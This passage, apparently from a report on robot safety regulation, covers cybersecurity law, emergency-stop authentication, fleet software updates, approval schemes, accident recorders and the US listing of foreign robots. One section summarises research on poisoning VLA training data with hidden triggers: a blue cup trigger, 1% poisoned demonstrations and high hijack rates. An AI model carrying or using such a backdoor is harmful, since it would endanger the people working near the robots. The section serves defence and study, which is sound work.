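Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty does not cover flaws that researchers have found but nobody has exploited, which is the case with Unitree's as far as published accounts show. From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a contact address for reports of such flaws and a policy for handling them, and will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay. A manufacturer that stopped answering researchers, as Makris and Finisterre report Unitree did, would then have a legal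 problem as well as public embarrassment.

ISO 10218:2025 is narrower than either law. It covers cybersecurity only where it affects the robot's safety, which includes tampering with a speed limit but not stealing a map. Engineers have to turn to security standards for the method. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) addresses the security of machines' safety controls, including authentication, use control and system integrity. ISO 10218 makes security part of the robot's safety assessment but does not set a security equivalent of a performance level.

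### Guidance on AI in operational technology

None of these security rules was written mainly for a machine controlled by a large AI model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, comes closer. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

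The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can be unreliable and invent information. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend setting thresholds at which a plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control.

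The guidance assumes that AI is further from the motors than it is in a robot. It uses the Purdue model, which divides industrial systems into levels from 0 (the sensors and motors) to 5 (the company's business network). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Many VLAs are built on language models, but the warehouse robot's VLA sends its targets directly to the motor controllers.

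Some of the advice therefore needs adapting for robots. The agencies prefer that a plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI standing access to the plant. That works for a model that predicts when a generator needs repair, but a robot has to receive its next task. A workable rule would let the fleet server choose from a fixed list of tasks and keep all outside connections away from the safety controller. The human in the loop would also have to control the robot mostly through limits set in advance.

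The advice on buying equipment transfers more easily. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask suppliers where AI is embedded in a product, where the model runs, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and whether the owner can disable the AI features. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that their AI can act inappropriately. The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards operators' plants require.

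### An emergency stop that asks for a password

Suppose the warehouse has a wall tablet with a button that stops every robot. A security audit finds that anyone can press it, so the security team adds a password. The safety team objects to the delay. If typing the password takes 5 seconds, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s travels 5 m in that time, and a person walking towards it covers another 8 m.

Both teams have a point, because an unprotected stop command on the network would let an intruder halt the warehouse at any time. Belliardi presents a draft overview of IEC 62443 that calls for including cybersecurity in the hazard analysis and considering the security programme's effects on functional safety. The two teams could go through the tablet's commands together and ask what would happen if the robot obeyed an unauthorised person or refused an authorised one.

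| Command | If the wrong person succeeds | If the right person fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, from a button on the robot | One robot stops needlessly | Somebody may be injured | No login |
| Stop, from the tablet or a wireless pendant | The fleet stops needlessly | Somebody may be injured | The device proves its identity, the user does not |
| Restart after a stop | A robot may move while somebody is beside it | Work waits | Login, and a check that the area is clear |
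| Raise the speed limit | The protective distance becomes too short | The robot stays slow | Login with a second factor, on site only |

The option in the second row resolves the conflict. The tablet can attach a message authentication code to each stop command, which added 0.36 ms on the wireless link in Beuster and colleagues' test. The robots can then reject commands from unknown devices without making the person at the tablet type a password. The tablet should hang where only staff can reach it, with a wired or onboard stop as a backup. Staff enter the password to restart the robots instead, because a delay at that point harms nobody.

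The protection can also fail. If the tablet's key expires overnight, the robots may reject a genuine stop command the next morning. The tablet therefore needs to exchange regular test messages with the robots, which should stop if the messages become invalid. Ladkin agrees with a colleague's suggestion that a security filter in front of a safety function needs the same assurance as that function, so a gateway that checks stop commands counts towards the stop function's performance level and reaction time.

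IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. A technical specification to succeed it was still being developed in May 2026, work that Belliardi calls "a challenge by itself".

The answers in the table hold for a robot on wheels. A needless stop can make a balancing humanoid fall, so an intruder who can send stop commands could injure people. For these robots, the teams might let the tablet order only a controlled descent to a stable pose, and reserve the immediate power cut for a button near the robot.

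## Training data, updates and approval that expires

Manufacturers routinely update their robots' software, and the robots accept each update because it carries a valid signature. If an update contains a mistake, or somebody has tampered with the data used to train it, the same secure channel delivers the problem to every robot without anyone having to break into one.

### How a fleet learns

Suppose a company operates 1,000 warehouse robots at 40 sites, all with the same VLA, and releases a new version every month:

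1. The robots record images, joint positions and the result of each grasp. They upload the dropped crates, the emergency stops and a sample of ordinary work. (Who has rights over these recordings is a separate question.)
2. Staff choose useful recordings and add demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm by remote control.
3. The company retrains the VLA on the old and new data.
4. Engineers test the new version in simulation and on a few robots.
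5. The company signs the new version and sends it to the whole fleet.

When a robot at one site drops an unfamiliar bag, the recording helps improve the robots at the other 39 sites. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore call this a "data flywheel", because companies with more data can improve their robots faster. They also say that companies find it hard to demonstrate compliance once operational data feeds back into updates, and suggest that standards specify a minimum record of where training data came from.

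### One bad update, 1,000 robots

Mistakes spread the same way. If a technician refits a camera slightly crooked at one site, its recordings show every crate 2 cm too far to the left. Once those recordings enter the training set, robots with correctly fitted cameras may start to miss the crates they reach for.

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a certain hardware fault in any month. On average, one robot a month develops it, which a warehouse can work around, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same month is about one in nine million. Now suppose each monthly update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a defect that affects every robot. The average is still one faulty robot a month, but the actual number is nearly always zero and occasionally 1,000.

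Engineers call this a common cause failure. IEC 61508 already requires them to consider it within a single safety function, where two redundant channels may fail for the same reason. But its limits on dangerous failures apply to each safety function separately, so a fleet can meet them even if one defect could affect every machine in it.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its threat detection software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Most of the damage was lost working time, but a similar fault in a fleet of balancing robots could make them fall over.

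The usual precaution is to release an update in stages. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure at each stage, for a common defect and a rare one.

| Stage | Hours of operation | Failure every 1,000 hours | Failure every 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for 3 days | 720 | 51% | 0.7% |
| 100 robots for 3 days | 7,200 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 1,000 robots for 3 days | 72,000 | Almost 100% | 51% |

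Staged release catches common defects early, but a rare defect will usually reach the whole fleet before anyone notices it. The robots should keep the previous version on board so that the company can switch back quickly.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data. One form gives the model a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that the robot behaves normally until a particular object or phrase appears and then does something else. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists such triggers as a threat to a robot's perception, planning and actions.

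Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested how little poisoned data an attacker would need by making 1% of the training demonstrations for four VLAs malicious. In simulation, when the trigger object was in view, the robots carried out the attacker's task in 78.2% of runs on average. Without the trigger, their success rate on normal tasks was only 3.8 percentage points below the published results for clean models.

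The researchers then trained a model for a real robot arm on four tasks, using 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones per task. The trigger was a blue cup, which the arm was supposed to ignore. The attacker wanted the arm to pick it up and put it on a plate.

| Result on the real arm | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed its own task, no trigger | 50 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Failed its own task, trigger present | Not reported | 72 of 80 |
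| Completed the attacker's task, trigger present | Not reported | 46 of 80 |

A difference of two trials in 80 could easily be chance, so a buyer who tested both models without the cup would have no reason to suspect either one. A record of failure-free hours does not help much, because a fleet could work for a million hours without encountering the trigger.

However, Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the training process as well as some of the data. That assumption fits a dishonest contractor or a compromised training server better than a warehouse worker who slips in two bad recordings. Earlier attacks, which mixed poisoned data into a more ordinary training process, reached at most 15.5% on average in the same simulations. The attacker's task was also harmless, and a runtime monitor would still have limited the arm's speed and reach.

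Removing a trigger is difficult. In one simulated test, Huang and colleagues retrained a poisoned model on clean data for 5,000 steps. The attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%, while success at normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. It is safer to return to a version from before the poisoning and retrain without the bad data, but the company can do that only if it has recorded which data went into each version.

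### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

Such records are central to *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement of 22 May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is voluntary and not specific to robots, but much of it suits a fleet's learning cycle.

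| Advice | How it would work for the fleet | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a signed log of the data's origin and changes, to which people can only add | Each recording carries the robot, site, software version and camera calibration | Well, though the physical details are an addition |
| Sign the original data, and have whoever changes it sign the change | A changed label leads back to a person | Well, but a crooked camera also produces validly signed images |
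| Abort training if the database fails its security check | The robots keep using the old version | Very well, because stopping a training run endangers nobody |
| Verify and validate whenever new data enters the model | Every monthly version needs testing | Well, at considerable cost |
| Find and remove unusual data before training | Software deletes recordings that differ from the rest | Poorly without review, since a near miss with a person is also unusual |
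| Obtain assurances about models trained by others | The VLA's supplier certifies that it knows of no compromised data | Well, but only for known problems |

The last row matters even to a company that collects all its own robot data, because many VLAs build on models trained on web images and text. The agencies warn that an attacker can poison some public image collections for as little as $60 by buying expired web addresses that the collections still link to.

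The agencies also explain how to tell poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in a system's input after its release. They say that slow changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. But in a warehouse, a new supplier's shiny packaging can cause an abrupt change without any attacker. Poisoning with a hidden trigger doesn't change performance until the trigger appears, as the real arm's 48 successes out of 80 show. A drift alarm is therefore useful for deciding when to retrain, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a system hasn't been poisoned.

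### Fast patches and slow revalidation

Safety approval normally covers one configuration of a product, so in practice it expires when the software is updated. If a full revalidation takes six weeks and the company retrains every month, each version is out of date by the time it passes, and the backlog keeps growing.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that safety assurance typically ends at deployment, so nothing governs behaviour after updates. They add that ISO 10218:2025 still mainly addresses pre-programmed robots and does not account for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that keep changing.

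Security flaws, however, are a reason to update quickly. After researchers publish a flaw like the one in Unitree's robots, attackers can exploit it during the six weeks it takes to test a patch. But an untested patch installed within a day could slow the processor enough to delay the stop command.

The best solution is to release security patches separately from functional changes. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to do this where technically feasible. If the Bluetooth software runs on its own processor and cannot affect the brakes, the company can patch it the same day after a short test. If the flaw is in the safety controller itself, the company can disconnect the vulnerable feature or lower the robots' speed until testing is complete. It should not bundle an urgent patch with a retrained VLA, because the company would then have to either delay the patch until the VLA's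 tests are finished or release the VLA without them.

### UN Regulation No. 156

Vehicle regulators have the most developed rules on software updates. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, applies to road and farm vehicles that permit software updates. In the EU, it has applied since 7 July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose manufacturers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's vehicle approval authority, the VCA.

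The regulation approves the manufacturer's update process along with the vehicle. The Informal Working Group on Cyber Security and Over the Air issues' *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which covers India's version of the rules, sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer obtains approval for its update management system and for the vehicle's update process.
2. Before each update, it assesses and records whether the change could directly or indirectly affect any approved system.
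3. If the change could not, the manufacturer may install the update without contacting the authority.
4. If it could, the manufacturer must first obtain an extended or new approval.
5. The authority periodically audits a sample of these decisions.

Under the UN text, the certificate for the management system lasts at most three years. The assessment must cover whether old test results still apply to the changed vehicle, and the same question applies to a retrained VLA. After a failed or interrupted wireless update, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish or recover. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the update.

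A software identification number can link each approval to the software it covers. The number changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, and an inspector can read it through a standard port. Regulators are still working out the details. In November 2025, 42 of the 43 parties present at WP.29 voted for amendments to the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. A May 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering, so that approvals could distinguish the software in new vehicles from the software in vehicles already on the road.

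Step 2 is the weak point for learned models. Retraining can change any part of a VLA's behaviour, so a company that honestly answers "could this affect an approved system?" will often have to say yes, and would need a new approval every month. A less careful company could answer no, and the authority might find out only if it sampled that decision.

### Predetermined change control plans

US medical device law deals with this by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve certain changes before manufacturers make them. Normally, a manufacturer has to decide whether each software change is important enough to require a new FDA submission. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that words such as "major" and "significant" have sometimes led it and manufacturers to different conclusions.

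Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices describes three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, including whether they will reach all devices or only some.
- A protocol for making each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
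- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission, as long as each new version passes the agreed tests. A version that fails, or a change outside the plan, cannot be released this way. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, manufacturers cannot deploy planned significant changes until an approved body has ratified them, as the NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* explains.

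Such a plan would suit monthly retraining because the company and the regulator negotiate the pass marks once, before anyone has a financial stake in a particular version. It works less well if the pass marks miss something. A device that classifies scans has a fairly clear output to test, while a VLA can change its speed, path, grip and distance from people all at once. The plan would therefore have to list what must stay the same as well as what may improve.

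### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU uses the term "substantial modification" in two laws, with different meanings. Under the AI Act, it means a change after sale that either alters the system's intended purpose, or affects its compliance with the Act and was not planned for in the initial conformity assessment. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count. This resembles the FDA's plan, but providers of some systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no one outside the company has to approve the planned changes.

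The Machinery Regulation sets a narrower test. The change can be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or added measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a warehouse operator that retrains the VLA itself could become the legal manufacturer of its own robots.

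The regulation also covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must take part in the conformity assessment.

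The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a camera model that keeps learning to recognise people while it works, and less clearly covers a model that the company trains with machine learning, freezes, and replaces every month. The fleet's behaviour evolves in both cases, and each monthly replacement changes 1,000 robots at once. The requirement for an outside assessment would not apply to the warehouse robot's VLA, because the scanner performs the safety function.

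### No learning after release

The simplest answer is to forbid models from learning in service, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 does for AI that can affect a safety function. This prevents robots from learning bad practices at a careless site. But a frozen model gradually goes out of date as packaging, lighting and floor plans change. The NSA, CISA and FBI guidance treats this decline as normal and recommends regular updates.

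A ban on learning in service does not prevent those updates, so it does not settle how much to test each one. If the robot has a memory, the ban would also have to cover stored experience as well as the model's parameters. The survey by Li and colleagues describes how false entries in an agent's memory can cause repeated unsafe behaviour without any change to the model. For example, a robot that stores "the left aisle is always empty" has learned something that could endanger a person in that aisle.

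### A better grip and a faster arm

Suppose the warehouse robots keep dropping soft bags, so the company collects new demonstrations and retrains the VLA. The grasp success rate rises from 94% to 97%. But the staff recorded the demonstrations at night in an empty aisle, where they could move the arm quickly, and the model learned their speed along with their grip. The arm now moves near people at 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s.

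With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the braking deceleration from the earlier example and 0.2 m for intrusion and uncertainty, the protective distance rises from 0.69 m to 0.92 m. An installation designed for 0.75 m is no longer safe, although the grasping test shows only an improvement. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to this update, including rules that do not legally cover warehouse robots.

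| Rules | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Check whether the old stopping tests still cover the robot. They do not, so it needs an extended or new approval before release. |
| FDA-style change control plan | If the plan allows better grasping but limits the arm to 0.5 m/s near people, reject this version. It can retrain the model or make a new submission. |
| EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Carry out a new conformity assessment if the unplanned speed increase affects compliance. The planned improvement in grasping would not require one. |
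| EU Machinery Regulation | Treat the update as a substantial modification if it did not foresee the change and the faster arm needs, for example, another scanner connected to the safety controller. If lowering the speed solves the problem, the update probably does not qualify. |
| No learning after release | Nothing extra, because the model learned before its release. Functional safety standards would still call for an analysis of the change's effects. |

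The Machinery Regulation is the only one of these certain to apply to the warehouse robot in the EU, from January 2027, but its test for modifications is among the least suited to this case. The test depends on what new protection the robot needs, which the company can determine only after noticing the change in speed. The FDA-style plan catches the problem most directly, but only if somebody thought to include arm speed. Every new version, whatever its purpose, should therefore go through the same safety measurements: speed near people, distance from them, gripping force and the number of protective stops.

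A runtime monitor that limits the arm to 0.5 m/s near people would keep the protective distance at 0.69 m whatever speed the new version commands, so the company could reserve the slow revalidation for changes to the monitor. But if an update raises the monitor's interventions from 3 to 40 an hour, the robots are relying on it far more than the original safety assessment assumed.

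## What robots record: privacy, national security and accident investigation

A company can notice that a monitor's interventions have risen from 3 to 40 an hour only if its robots record them. The recordings also show the people nearby, the layout of the building and the goods on the shelves. Privacy law limits how much of this data the company can keep, but investigators may need it after an accident. Some governments also restrict robots because a foreign company could see the recordings or take control of the robots.

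### Why a robot cannot simply collect less

A phone app can leave the camera off if it doesn't need it, but the warehouse robot needs its camera to find the crate and to see a hand above the scanner's beam. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore note that switching off a robot's sensors also reduces its capability.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. The principle does not forbid cameras, but a company that needs an image for a tenth of a second may have no right to keep it for a month.

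| Purpose | What the robot or company needs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a person | Distance, speed and rough outline | Less than a second |
| Find the way | A map of walls and shelves, without people | Until the layout changes |
| Explain an accident | Images, scans and commands from before and after | Until the investigation and any legal claims end |
| Retrain the VLA | Selected recordings | As long as the company must trace what went into a version |

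None of these purposes normally requires a name or a face. But blurring every face before storage could remove evidence, such as whether an injured worker was looking at the robot. Blurring also may not hide the worker's identity, because colleagues can recognise a person by height, walk and shift.

Privacy problems often begin when recordings leave the robot. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through contractors who labelled them for AI training. iRobot said the participants had agreed to share data. The vacuum cleaner needed its camera to avoid furniture, but it could do that without anyone looking at the images.

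### Ownership, changing sensitivity and retention

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore list twelve gaps in how companies govern robot data. The table illustrates five of them with invented examples from the warehouse.

| Gap | In the warehouse | What a standard could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and rights | The robot's maker, the warehouse operator and the owner of the goods all want the recordings | Common names for the roles, with basic responsibilities for each |
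| Changing sensitivity | The robot turns from an empty aisle into the first-aid room | Labels for the context, and privacy rules that change with it |
| Minimisation against forensics | One site deletes everything each night, another keeps everything for years | Retention periods that depend on the stage of use and on events |
| Data across borders | The robot is in Munich, its server in Ohio and a support technician in Shenzhen | Model architectures, and tags that show where data must stay |
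| Incident data | The maker, the insurer and the police all ask for the same video | A procedure for using the data, with limits |

The white paper identifies these gaps but does not propose who should own the data or how many days to keep it. Contracts often decide both. In the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, the consultant Mothusi Pahl distinguishes the product a customer pays for, such as a stock count, from everything else the sensors record along the way. He argues that customers give up this second record if they do not name it in the contract. He advises them to claim ownership of it and to let the maker train on it only under a licence the customer can revoke.

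European customers have stronger rights because, since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given users of connected products access to the data those products generate. Makers also need a contract with the user before they can use the non-personal data. Neither the Act nor such a contract removes the rights of workers whom a robot records.

Rules that change with the context could leave some accidents unrecorded. If the robot stopped recording at the door of the first-aid room, there would be no record of it hitting a patient inside. It could instead keep recording into a short memory that overwrites itself and that nobody can open unless an accident occurs.

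Data stored in one country can still be accessed from another. Under European guidance, letting a technician outside the EU view a robot's camera remotely can count as a transfer abroad, even if the file is stored only in the EU. Pahl points out that the US CLOUD Act covers data held by American providers wherever their servers are. China's 2021 rules for cars require "important data" to stay in the country unless it passes a security assessment, and this category includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. A robot maker with customers in the EU, the US and China may therefore need separate storage, support staff and training sets for each.

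### What an accident record must hold

Suppose the robot's arm strikes a worker on the shoulder. A video shows the contact, but it does not show whether the VLA missed the worker, the monitor reacted late, somebody had raised the speed limit or a remote operator was steering. An investigator would need at least the following:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Camera images, scans and joint positions, all on one clock | What could the robot have detected, and when? |
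| Versions and settings of the VLA and the monitor | Which software was running? |
| The instruction, and the VLA's output before any correction | What movement did the VLA request? |
| The command that reached the motors, and the measured movement | Did the monitor or a fault change it? |
| Overrides, stops and muted sensors, with the person or program responsible | Had anyone weakened the protection? |
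| Every change of control between the VLA, the monitor and a person | Who or what was in control at the moment of contact? |

The robot has to store the VLA's output itself, because the model may not produce the same movement from the same images again.

Synchronized clocks matter as much as what the logs contain. If a remote operator takes over 50 milliseconds (ms) before contact, but the clock on the operator's console is 100 ms ahead of the robot's, the log shows the takeover 50 ms after contact. An investigator would then attribute the operator's movement to the vision-language-action (VLA) model.

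### Event recorders and log retention

Cars have two kinds of recorder that could serve as models for robots. An event data recorder, covered by UN Regulation No. 160, continuously overwrites a few seconds of data and keeps them only after a crash. EU law forbids it to store anything that would identify the individual car or its owner. A data storage system for automated driving, required by UN Regulation No. 157, records whether the driver or the automated system was in control.

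Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). The recorder, which no law requires, would continuously log a robot's sensor data and internal status so that investigators could find out why the robot acted as it did.

| Recorder or log | Contents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags | About 5 seconds before the crash and a fraction of a second after |
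| Data storage for automated driving | Switching on and off, requests to the driver, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions | Until newer entries overwrite it |
| Ethical black box (proposal) | Sensor data, decisions and internal status | No legal period |
| EU Machinery Regulation, all machines with such software | Interventions, and versions of safety software installed after sale | 5 years after each installation |
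| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Decisions by software-based safety systems | 1 year after collection |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least 6 months |

The two car recorders together show how a car moved and whether the driver or the automated system was in control, but neither has to store camera images. The timestamps for automated driving need to be accurate only to within a second. In one second, the warehouse robot and a person approaching it get 2.6 m closer to each other. Five seconds of recording can also be too short to show how a crash began, and in December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, decided to require 20 seconds.

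The Machinery Regulation's logs exist exclusively to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the law, so an injured worker cannot rely on these clauses to obtain them. The one-year duty also covers only safety systems, which excludes the warehouse robot's VLA. The manufacturer would have to log a new version of the monitor, but would not have to record why the arm moved.

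The text published by the Council of the EU (2023) requires a machine's instructions to explain what to do after an accident or breakdown, but the list of required contents does not mention preserving the log. Someone who follows the instructions, frees the arm and restarts the robot could overwrite the evidence.

Memory that continually overwrites old recordings is still the best compromise between privacy and investigation. Two cameras that each produce 5 megabits per second fill 4.5 gigabytes an hour. If the robot keeps only the minute before and the minute after each protective stop, it saves a tenth of that at three stops an hour. At 40 stops an hour, the two-minute periods would overlap and the robot could keep almost everything, so the company would need a narrower trigger for saving footage.

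More seriously, triggers can miss the failure investigators most need to see. A robot that fails to detect a worker does not stop, so it saves nothing. Contact sensors would trigger a save after a collision. For a near miss, the robot needs a button that lets the worker save the last few minutes of data.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A complete recording is of little use to authorities who see only part of it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped and then dragged her about 6 m. According to the suspension order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued on 24 October, the video it saw at a meeting with Cruise after the crash ended with the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that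 it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

NHTSA found that Cruise's written crash reports had also left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

The car had recorded what investigators needed, including that the software had misclassified the impact, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. An ordinary event data recorder, which stops a fraction of a second after the impact, could have missed the second movement. A robot should therefore keep recording until somebody has secured the scene, and the authority should receive the original data as well as the company's account of it.

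### Accidents that nobody has to report

Investigators also have to learn that an accident happened. The main reporting rules use different triggers and deadlines.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, once its high-risk duties apply | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or critical infrastructure |
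| US standing order on automated vehicle crashes, as amended in June 2025 | Automation was on within 30 seconds of a crash that, for example, killed someone, sent someone to hospital or hit a pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for some lesser crashes of self-driving cars |
| US workplace rules | An employee dies, is admitted to hospital, or loses a limb or an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
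| UK workplace rules | Death, listed injuries, more than seven days off normal work, or a listed "dangerous occurrence" | Immediate notice and a report within 10 days for the most serious; 15 days for long absences |

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's causes. This would protect a robot's memory from a hasty update. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and the warehouse robot is probably not one, because its scanner, not its AI, performs the safety function.

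Several serious events would escape all of these rules if they happened in the United States:

- The arm breaks a worker's finger, and a clinic treats it without admitting the worker. The employer only has to enter the injury in its own records.
- A service robot in a shop knocks down a customer, who goes to hospital. The customer is not an employee and the robot is not a road vehicle.
- The arm swings at a worker's head, and the worker ducks.
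- A humanoid falls over in a private home and lands beside a child.

Consumer product laws may cover some accidents at home. In the UK, a shop would have to report a customer's injury if an ambulance took the customer straight to hospital for treatment. The British list of dangerous occurrences also includes events that hurt nobody, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, but it doesn't include a robot's failure to detect a person.

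Near misses matter more for a fleet than for a single machine. If the same VLA fails to detect a kneeling worker once at each of 40 sites, the pattern is visible only to someone who receives all 40 reports. NASA has run a confidential system for collecting such reports in aviation since 1976, and it removes names before sharing its findings. A similar system for robots would need the software version and the saved recording, but not the worker's name.

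### The US listing of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. New models of listed equipment cannot obtain the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC (2026) cites a determination by a White House-convened interagency body, which warned of dependence on foreign suppliers and of attackers who could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to spy on Americans. The FCC must implement such determinations and cannot add products on its own initiative, according to its fact sheet (2026).

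According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the FCC's definition of advanced robotic devices covers mobile ground robots that work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and software that controls functions such as navigation. The definition excludes cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots, though drones have their own entry on the FCC's list. The warehouse robot is therefore covered, but its arm would not be if it were bolted to the floor. Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that the FCC clarified in August that driverless warehouse vehicles on fixed routes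 may also be covered.

A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that parts from allied countries count as foreign and that where a robot is designed does not matter for this test.

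| Case | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| Robots already bought | Owners may keep using them |
| Models already authorised | Sales may continue, and makers may install certain software fixes until at least January 2029 |
| Hardware changes to those models | Need a separate waiver |
| New models with approval from the Department of War | Exempt; makers must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit a plan for US manufacturing |
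| Purchases by the federal government | Unaffected |
| Imports for research and testing | Up to 4,000 units; the FCC has proposed 40 |

Without the exception for software, makers could not have sent security patches to robots already in use. The limit on hardware could still hinder safety, for example if a maker wanted to replace a scanner that misses kneeling people. The FCC granted its first hardware waiver for a robot in October 2026, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the waiver went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots.

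### Arguments for and against the listing

The determination relies on incidents as well as predictions. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes one from early 2026, in which a flaw exposed the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots. The determination also cites the flaws in Unitree's robots.

Alden, in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, argues that rules on where data is stored would not be enough, because they would not stop a maker from withholding updates, switching robots off or taking control of them. He also thinks acting now is cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. Another supporter, former robotics executive Robert Little, told Demaitre (2026) in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* that the risk extends beyond any one brand because of the Chinese government's authority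 over companies in China.

That argument supports restrictions on China better than restrictions on every foreign country. Project DISCO, a publication of the technology trade association CCIA, objects that equipment from a close ally does not raise the same concerns. CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's 2026 additions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, but the estimate covers other products as well as robots, and CCIA opposes the breadth of the rules.

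The listing also leaves existing risks in place. Unitree's G1, one of the models with published flaws, can still be sold, while a safer successor would need an exemption. Ma (2026) reported in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, that Unitree has warned investors that future models may not reach the US market.

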